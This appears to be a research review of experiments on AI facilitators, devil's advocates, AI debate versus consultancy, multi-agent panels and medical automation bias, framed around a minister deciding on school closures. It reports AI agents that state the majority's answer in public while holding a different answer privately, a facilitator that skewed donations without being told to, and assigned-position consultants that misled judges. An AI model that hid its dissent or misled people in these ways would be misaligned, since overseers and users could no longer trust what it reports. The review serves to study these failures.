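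About 80% of the decisions in the 2026 experiment still went the seniors' way. We can't tell whether this was a failure, because neither the stable choice nor the bold one was correct. But several juniors saw little point in an AI that changed the mood but not the result. Lee and colleagues suggest asking each member to reply briefly to the AI's objection before the group votes. In a ministry, that would at least stop the minister from scrolling past the question about nurses, and would be less trouble than a formal written answer.

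### AI that facilitates without opposing

A facilitator tries to improve a discussion without taking a side. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested facilitation on a much larger scale, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group of five had ten minutes to choose a city for an international sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which the full set of 30 facts clearly favoured a city called Eldoron, but each member's share made another city, Myloria, look best.

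Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder that members might know different things. In others, an ordinary participant or GPT-4o acted as facilitator. The facilitators didn't have the facts about the cities. They were told to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and called on people by name much more often than the human facilitators did.

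| Help | Every member shared a fact | Group chose the best city | Facts mentioned favoured the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One reminder | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

GPT-4o followed its instructions. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups with no help, mostly because the least active members contributed more. But they did not choose better; the differences in the third column are small enough to be due to chance.

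The last column shows the share of groups that would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the good and bad points raised in their own discussion. Even with no help, 60% of groups had mentioned enough to get the right answer, about twice the share that chose it. The extra facts raised this figure by only three percentage points. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups gave facts about Myloria more weight than facts about the other cities, probably because everyone had arrived preferring it.

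An AI can also contribute facts to the discussion. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 student teams a version of the pilot-selection task that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had used in 2006. The students talked face to face and could consult a chatbot called Alex on a laptop. Some teams had three members, and Alex had all the facts they held between them. Others had two members, and Alex had the facts a third would have held.

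Teams whose Alex had all the facts decided more accurately than teams with no AI. Teams whose Alex had only some of the facts did not, even though Alex had facts that nobody else did. Members could not confirm those facts, and they tended to mistrust Alex and use its information badly. A fully informed Alex could recommend the best candidate, and at least one member would already know each fact it cited.

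The better result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of access to information than for that of facilitation. A ministry could get some of the same benefit by giving its assistant the rosters, case counts and school-meal figures, though the assistant still wouldn't know for certain which policy was best. The worse result suggests a risk for any AI objector that relies on evidence the group hasn't seen. The group will probably take an objection about staff absence more seriously if the official who keeps the rosters can confirm it immediately.

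*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports two studies of AI facilitation on a task with no right answer. Groups of three divided real donations, $7,200 in all, among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes. One study compared three AI models among 204 people. The other, with 675 people, compared no facilitator with two versions of Gemini, one that mainly summarised and one that looked for problems such as weak reasons or hasty agreement and asked questions about them.

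Neither version significantly increased agreement. There was little room for an increase, because groups already agreed closely after talking. They had an incentive to agree, since agreement gave their choices more influence over the donations. Agreement is also a poor measure of the questioning version, which most often stepped in when people agreed too early or gave no reasons, because a facilitator that does this well might leave a group less united.

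Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the transcripts show that people took turns no more equally than before, and that they spoke slightly less because the AI took up some of the time.

The facilitators also affected how groups divided the money. Groups with the questioning version gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarising version gave it 3.8 points less. Nobody had told Gemini to disfavour that charity. Parisi and colleagues think Gemini repeated splits members had proposed, including unusual ones, and that the repetition made them look like natural starting points. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that leaving out opposition doesn't make an AI neutral. In a decision about closing schools, for example, a summary that repeats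 "four weeks" three times could lead the group to settle on that length even if nobody has justified it.

### Drawing out information and making groups use it

A newer experiment is considerably more encouraging than these results, which might suggest that AI can make a discussion fuller or more pleasant but not much more accurate. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose which of three academics to hire in a hidden-profile task. Their facilitator combined the two approaches. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate for another candidate.

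After each new message in the discussion, GPT-5 scored three types of message it could send, including devil's advocacy, from 0 to 100 by how much each would help. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote that type of message. Otherwise it stayed silent. Devil's advocacy scored high when members agreed quickly and nobody had raised an objection. GPT-5 wasn't given the candidates' ratings or told which candidate was best.

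Some groups shared one facilitator that everyone could see, while in others each member had a private one. Under each arrangement, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without AI.

Several differences might explain why this worked when Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator didn't. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, and it sent messages when it judged they would help, rather than every 90 seconds. The task was also easier in one respect, because the members didn't all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. Human groups do much better on hidden profiles when they disagree at the start.

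Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, whereas Alsobay and colleagues accepted a majority. Groups with AI were far more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last holdout in groups where two members already had the right answer. That helps when a committee needs unanimity, but it is a slightly unexpected result for a system that includes a devil's advocate.

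No experiment here directly tests whether drawing out information does more than opposition. Most people in Córdova and colleagues' AI groups received both summaries and devil's advocate messages, so the effect of either alone is unknown. An obvious next step would be to give some groups only the summaries and nudges, and others only the objections.

The evidence suggests that information alone is not enough to improve decisions. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator got more facts into the discussion but did not improve decisions. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not reliably more than 1.7, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with a shared facilitator, so something other than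 the number of facts must have helped them.

The groups may have made better use of the facts they had. An objector could help by asking a group to reconsider its favourite in light of something a member has already said. Human devil's advocates have improved decisions on hidden profiles, tasks in which members hold different information, although that experiment didn't isolate this step either. Chiang and colleagues' results suggest that an objector can help even when everyone has the same information, but the effect was small and uncertain.

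In the school case, I think this means the assistant should do the two jobs in order. It first gets the official with the rosters to say how many nurses have young children. It then asks the minister whether the closure still makes sense with that many nurses at home. If the assistant does only the first job, the figure may be recorded in the minutes without changing the decision.

### Which studies had a right answer

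Four of these projects checked decisions against a right answer. Lee and colleagues measured how people felt and how much they wrote. Parisi and colleagues measured agreement, participation, preferences and the allocation of money, but nobody can say which allocation was correct.

| Study | Right answer | Effect on accuracy | People's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Whether the defendant reoffended | Small gain from live objections to RiskComp | Most accurate groups rated themselves lowest |
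| Alsobay and colleagues | Best city by design | No reliable change | Similar ratings of the task and group |
| Zercher and colleagues | Best pilot by design | Gain only when the AI had all the facts | Mistrust of the AI with partial facts |
| Córdova and colleagues | Best academic by design | 32.6% to 56.5% | Shared facilitator preferred to private ones |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | None | Not measurable | Counterarguments liked; private channel felt less safe |
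| Parisi and colleagues | None | Not measurable | Facilitators preferred to none |

Tasks with known right answers aren't all equally useful for judging an objector. In a hidden-profile task, people usually start with a wrong preference, so an objector has few sound decisions to undo. Predicting recidivism is closer to a minister's problem, because some groups start out right and even a careful prediction can fail. But Chiang and colleagues reported overall accuracy and reliance on RiskComp, not how often an objection led a group to abandon a correct prediction.

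## Experiments in which AI systems argue with each other

Experimenters have to record people's answers before and after an objection to learn how often it makes them abandon a correct answer. Two recent experiments on AI debate did this in enough detail to calculate both a rescue rate and a harm rate. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or AI judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer.

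### One adviser or two

In a consultancy on school closure, the minister would get one assistant, which would argue for a randomly assigned position whether or not the evidence supported it. If the position matched the minister's view, the assistant would be a flatterer, and if it didn't, something close to a devil's advocate. In a debate, the minister would get both kinds of assistant at once. Debate resembles dialectical inquiry, except that the judge doesn't help build either case.

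A typical debate has five steps:

1. The judge reads the question, chooses an answer and rates their confidence in it.
2. Each debater argues for its assigned answer.
3. The judge may put questions to either debater.
4. The debaters reply, usually for three rounds in all.
5. The judge answers again and gives a new confidence rating.

In a consultancy, the judge questions the single adviser in much the same way. Some experimenters have the debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's latest argument. This removes any advantage from speaking second, which was also a problem in early research on dialectical inquiry. These experimenters show the judge the transcript only once it is finished. Judges often can't see the material the debaters are arguing from.

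Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a judge who can solve only fairly easy problems could in principle certify answers to vastly harder ones by following a long enough debate. Early experiments were less encouraging, according to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. A 2024 experiment, also with a hidden passage, found that debates between stronger AI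 systems helped weaker AI judges. In another 2024 experiment, without a hidden passage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

The hidden passage probably mattered because it let the debaters give the judge new facts. A debater who has read the passage can point out a false quotation and quote the sentence that refutes it. Debaters who know only what the judge knows can add only arguments. Likewise, a minister would learn more from two assistants with access to the hospital rosters than from two who had only the minister's own briefing.

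### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Most of the early experiments used questions on which judges had no strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because many people have strong opinions about it. They recruited 34 judges whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, with scientific references to cite in each role.

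Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time, so people who always believed it would have scored about 50%.

Judges with mainstream views ended at 71.1% after debate and 56.0% after consultancy. Sceptics ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. A direct test of whether debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics was also inconclusive (p = .13).

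Consultancy also made people more confident in wrong answers than debate did. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate. Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. The scores were 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. If judges meant their ratings as probabilities, the ratings they gave after consultancy were less accurate than rating every answer at 50%, which would score 0.25. Judges were overconfident after debate too, especially when they gave ratings above 80%.

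### Science questions and a larger group of judges

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. They wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 specific points. For example, one pair was about whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in turns of at most 100 words.

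The study had 507 human judges in five experiments, but the main comparison used far fewer. Among 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy did not change reliably (51.3% to 48.8%).

The two groups' unequal starting points weaken this comparison. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing gives on a question with two options. Even a useless debate would have raised the group's score if it had made some people guess again, though not past 50%. More of the debate group also began with a false belief about the general topic (45 of 92, compared with 32 of 80), which left more errors to correct. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance.

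In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one point and then answered a question about a related one. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. It is still unclear whether the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. Carro and colleagues suggest that it did here, because the score is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the original question, but the uncertainty on the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better.

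Consultancy again raised average confidence, from 57 to 73 out of 100, without improving accuracy. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68. When small groups discussed a debate they had all read, their confidence rose by another five points, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. A committee that reads an AI debate may therefore be just as accurate if it votes without discussing the debate first.

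### Rescue and harm rates

Both papers report how often judges changed their answers, which is enough to calculate the rescue and harm rates. The last column gives the break-even point, the initial accuracy above which advice with these rates makes people less accurate.

| Experiment | Format | Rescue rate | Harm rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% | 60% |
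| | Debate | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% | 48% |
| | Debate | 35% | 11% | 77% |

Debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. Its advantage came from misleading fewer of the judges who were already right, presumably because one debater always argued for their answer. Economic models of opposed experts predict something similar, since each side has reason to expose what the other leaves out. The harm rate in the last row comes from only 4 of 38 people, so the close agreement between the two debate figures is partly luck.

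Rahman and colleagues' data also allow a rough test of a devil's advocate that always objects. In 223 of the consultancies, the consultant happened to argue against the judge's first answer. Judges switched to the right answer 75% of the time when their first answer was wrong, but they also abandoned a right first answer 51% of the time (61% among mainstream judges). At these overall rates, objections raise accuracy only if judges' first answers are right less than 60% of the time, which is again the break-even point. These judges started above it, and the objections lowered their accuracy from 63% to 59%.

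At those rates, a lone objector would reduce a minister's accuracy from 80% to 54%. A debate with the rates in the table would reduce it only to 77%. Real experts would probably do better, because people who are usually right tend to know why and should be harder to dissuade. But the figures suggest that an AI that attacks a plan should be paired with one that defends it, even if the user already favours the plan.

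Whether to close schools is also a harder kind of question than those in these experiments, where every claim was true or false and a debater could often settle the matter with one good citation. A minister has to forecast an outbreak and weigh lost schooling against infections, and no debater can look up the answer.

### AI systems as judges

If an advisor debates internally, the judge is usually another AI. Carro and colleagues therefore had several language models, all from 2025 or earlier, judge the same debates.

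| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions from their training, so debate could correct few errors but risked changing many right answers to wrong ones. Gemma's accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish good arguments from ones that were merely fluent.

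The researchers also told some judges to start from a true or false general belief, so that they would make more mistakes. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given, though the shift was not reliable.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. Debate did better than consultancy for every AI judge they tried, and GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it judged in the role of a person with a given background and opinions. Their results may be better because their debaters had references to cite, which would fit the earlier finding that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information.

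### Panels that agree too easily

An internal advisor can also be a panel of models that discuss a question and report one answer, in the hope that a member who notices a problem will persuade the rest. Carro and colleagues tested this by having AI judges discuss each debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures for judges in the minority were 17% and 9%.

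In panels of different models, the opposite happened, and wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones. These panels also had varied personas, so the mixture of models may not fully explain the difference. The result for uniform panels is also uncertain, because the difference in the three-judge panels could be due to chance after accounting for the judges' stated confidence (p = .22). Requiring the three copies to agree was more clearly harmful. It cut accuracy from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels whose majority had been right no longer gave the right answer.

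*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically when a minority with the right answer can win. Each agent has a private answer and a public one. An agent that sees a majority against it states the majority's answer with probability $c$, the withholding rate, and then adopts that answer privately with probability $a$. An agent that doesn't withhold its own answer states it, and agents that see disagreement may reconsider. Reconsidering moves agents from wrong answers to right ones at a net rate $\gamma$.

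Suppose nearly every agent starts out wrong. In each round, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied by

$$1 + (1-c)\gamma - ca$$

The middle term is the gain from dissent that agents state openly, and the last is the loss from agents that go along with the majority and come to agree with it. The minority grows only if the gain is larger, which means

$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

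With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, the right answer dies out if agents withhold disagreement more than 55% of the time, however long they talk. The model also assumes that reconsidering tends to lead to the truth. If $\gamma$ is negative, open dissent doesn't help either.

Mansuri and colleagues measured these rates in teams of nine different models working on hidden profiles. After each round, they asked every agent for its answer again, telling it that nobody else would see the reply. They counted a difference between the two answers as withholding.

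The further a team's withholding rate was above the threshold, the less the team gained from discussion. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. To test whether withholding was the cause, the researchers set the rate directly for four of the models. Making agents always repeat the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Preventing them from doing so helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private.

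Models that reason step by step before answering withheld less information, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only facts that supported their own choice. Switching the reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The agents could post only a recommendation and at most one fact per round, so the effect may differ when they can argue freely.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared AI groups with human ones on another of Peter Wason's puzzles, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each of 100 recorded human groups, Shao built a matching AI group in which every agent started with the answer that one participant had given before the discussion.

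Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the matching AI groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy, so a unanimous panel should not reassure a minister much. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of all the groups were unanimous and wrong.

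### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of the reasoning model mostly reached the same answer on their own, so conformity doesn't explain all of that agreement. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other on the original puzzle, the share of groups in full agreement fell from 87% to 31% for chat groups, but only from 100% to 91% for reasoning groups.

A majority vote improves on one advisor only if the advisors make different mistakes. If three independent advisors are each right 70% of the time, their majority will be right 78% of the time. If they all get the same questions wrong, the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as one advisor. Copies of one model are closer to the second case, as were the AI forecasters described earlier.

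Adding members to a panel helps little. The earlier formula for how many independent forecasters a panel is worth, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, approaches $1/\rho$ as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. The nine were worth about two independent votes, and a panel of such models could not be worth more than 2.6, however large it was. Panels of human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

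Mixing models from different companies helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel's 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they still did better than any single judge. The benefit may shrink over time, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

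Debate could still improve on voting if it exposed errors that the panel members share, but the gains so far are small. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), reading other agents' reasoning raised individual agents' accuracy on disputed questions from 42% to 46%. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time with or without that reasoning, and the reasoning required 57% more text. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found small improvements over an initial majority vote, but debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers than having each agent think again alone, with increases of 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

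### When structure helps

Better control of the discussion can greatly improve accuracy when agents hold different facts. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a program that monitors a hidden-profile discussion and chooses the next step. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, request a new fact, or call on the agent that has said least. Across 12 models, agents using the best version chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 26% when they took turns. Agents that had all the facts but no discussion chose correctly 70% of the time.

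Babu and colleagues then removed each kind of intervention in turn. Results worsened most without the call to the quietest agent, while removing the challenge had only a modest effect. This comparison, which the experiments on human groups lack, suggests that drawing out facts matters more than opposition for AI panels. People may be different, since human groups often mention the decisive facts but give them too little weight.

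Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, tested a more elaborate procedure on a wider range of tasks. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash defined the problem, a second proposed options, a third challenged them and a fourth combined the results. They worked in fixed stages and produced a decision, a list of unresolved objections and a minority report. Another AI model scored the results out of 10.

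| Task | Structured panel | One model alone | Unstructured debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profiles (5 tasks) | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
| Policy analysis (10 tasks) | 8.55 | 8.82 | 8.03 |
| Routine decisions (5 tasks) | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 |
| All 45 tasks | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 |

The panel did better than one model alone only on hidden-profile tasks, and the margin was small. It did much worse on routine decisions, probably because the procedure made simple questions complicated. It also used about 62 times as much text. Some categories had only five tasks and an AI did the scoring, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which is a reason not to convene a panel for routine decisions such as choosing the date of a press conference.

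Even the advantage on hidden profiles may not apply to a ministry. Hidden profiles are hard for people because nobody has read everything, but one assistant can read the case counts, the rosters and the school-meal figures together. Giving each copy a different file, as suggested earlier, would make their views less alike, but it would also create a hidden profile for the panel to solve.

The minority report is a better reason to use such a panel. It would show the user disagreements that otherwise stay hidden within the panel, and 98% of Prakash's sessions produced one. The minister could read that the panel favoured closure but that one member still objected over nurses' childcare. However, the user may not need a panel to learn of such objections. The model working alone wrote almost no minority reports, but it listed an average of 10.5 risks and 7.3 objections per task, compared with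 the panel's 4.3 and 3.8.

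## Medical evidence on wrong AI advice and built-in challenge

In medical trials, specialists work in their own field on cases with known answers, a combination that almost none of the experiments described so far had. These trials show fairly well how strongly incorrect AI advice draws doctors away from the right diagnosis, but they provide much less evidence on whether a built-in challenge helps them correct the error.

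### How far wrong advice pulls doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

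| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including three on which both groups had equally good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 points in first-choice diagnosis. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Like the data analysts who followed an agent's randomly chosen opinion, these physicians had training that might have protected them but didn't do so well enough.

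The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Some physicians presumably abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the planted error, which is automation bias. Others would have missed the diagnosis anyway and only lacked the help that the error-free group received.

*Augmentation or erosion* summarises a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

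Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did include a baseline in their 2023 experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Physician's Weekly, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They worked on two cases alone, then three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with standard predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with biased predictions. If those figures held elsewhere, AI advice would reduce overall accuracy once more than about 28% of predictions were biased.

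About half of the participants (226, according to The Hospitalist) also saw explanations of the AI's predictions, but the explanations didn't offset the damage. This is a useful warning for designers, although an explanation is almost the opposite of a challenge because it supports the prediction.

Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Built-in challenge could lead doctors to ignore good advice more often.

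The pull may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in written cases. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which doctors had a chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the notes would also have looked alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

### Why two pathology studies found such different rates

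Two studies counted how often pathologists gave up a correct judgement after seeing AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order.

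| | Rosbach and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 28 | 8 |
| Readings with AI | 560 | 5,264 |
| Quality of the AI | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Wrong in 2.3% of readings |
| Right judgements lost to an AI error | 38 (7%) | 12 (0.2%) |
| Wrong judgements corrected | 29 | 477 |

Most of the difference probably comes from how often the AI was wrong. In Guo and colleagues' study, it was wrong in only 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Pathologists can therefore have been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings. They adopted the AI's error in 12 of those, or at least 31%, so its wrong predictions were still persuasive.

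The scoring also affects how many judgements count as lost. Rosbach and colleagues may count one when a pathologist's estimate slips from 26% to 24%, whereas a lung pathologist has to choose a different diagnosis for the judgement to count as lost. On average, the AI brought the tumour-cell estimates closer to the truth, even though it moved more of them to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right.

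Pathologists also change their minds without being misled by AI. With AI, 32 of the lung readings (0.6%) got worse, but in 20 of these the pathologist had not adopted an AI error. Neither study had people repeat the task without AI, so we don't know how many judgements would have changed without it.

In Rosbach and colleagues' study, time pressure made the errors that followed wrong AI advice larger but not more frequent. Experts abandoned 19 correct judgements out of 280 both with and without a 10-second countdown, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

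Guo and colleagues' figures imply that the AI corrected slightly more than half of the wrong diagnoses and turned under 1% of the right ones wrong. The break-even point, the initial accuracy above which advice does more harm than good, is then nearly 99%, so even excellent pathologists could benefit. The lone consultant in the COVID-19 experiment had a far lower break-even point, but it took its side at random, while the pathology AI was nearly always right, so an objector's accuracy probably matters more than the format of its objections.

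### Procedures that force a second look

Doctors were building challenge into diagnosis long before they had AI advisers. One method is deliberate reflection, a kind of devil's advocacy that a doctor can do alone. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present but aren't. The doctor then does the same for the alternative diagnoses.

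Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested deliberate reflection in 2010 with 36 medical residents. The residents first studied some cases, then diagnosed others that looked similar but had different causes. Second-year residents tended to give the familiar diagnosis, and deliberate reflection improved their accuracy. But in 2018 Kathryn Lambe and colleagues found that guided reflection had no effect among medical students, who may not have known enough to benefit from it.

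Telling doctors to be careful seems to help very little. In 2014 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some residents to work quickly and others to be thorough. The thorough group took longer and was right 45.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the quick group.

Checklists have a mixed record as well. Matthew Sibbald and colleagues had 191 residents examine a patient simulator with a heart condition and then check their diagnosis with a checklist. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but the gain came from residents who were allowed to examine the simulator again. In a small pilot trial of checklists in real consultations, John Ely and Mark Graber found no reliable overall reduction in diagnostic errors. Checking a diagnosis may help mainly when the doctor examines the patient again, much as AI debate helps most when it brings in new facts.

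None of those trials involved AI advice, but *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* studied it. A list of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and neither additional step-by-step reasoning nor further analysis made up for the loss.

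Another approach is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. This supports using AI in either order. To find out whether committing first protects doctors against wrong advice, researchers would need to plant errors in the AI's advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, and vary the order.

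In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after seeing an AI's suggestions, and their second rankings were more accurate. Because all the students ranked them before seeing the suggestions, the exercise can't show whether ranking first helped.

Committing first can also backfire if the AI learns what the doctor thinks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave models difficult published cases along with a clinician's suggested diagnosis, which was either correct or plausibly wrong. The suggestions could steer the models toward accurate or harmful recommendations. As with flattery, the remedy is for the doctor to write down the first diagnosis without showing it to the AI.

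### Alerts, silence and a missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomised clinicians to an AI that objects to their diagnosis by default. The closest system is AI Consult, which clinicians used in primary care clinics in Nairobi. It checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert only when it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it.

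Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI group drew a red alert at the first check. By the end, this fell to 35%, while the rate for clinicians who didn't see the alerts stayed between 45% and 50%. Some of the fall could reflect better notes rather than better care, because the alerts are based on what clinicians write down.

The response varied widely. The clinicians best at resolving red alerts went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Those worst at it got worse again towards the end, and the researchers suspected that they had generally disengaged. An advisor that objected at every visit would probably cause more clinicians to disengage.

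An AI can also express doubt by staying silent. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned clinicians to an ordinary AI or one that withheld its prediction when it was unsure. Withholding doubtful predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more conditions. They may have taken silence to mean nothing was wrong. An advisor that objects only sometimes could create the same false reassurance, so it should probably distinguish "I checked and found no problem" from "I can't tell".

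### Diagnostic systems with an internal challenger
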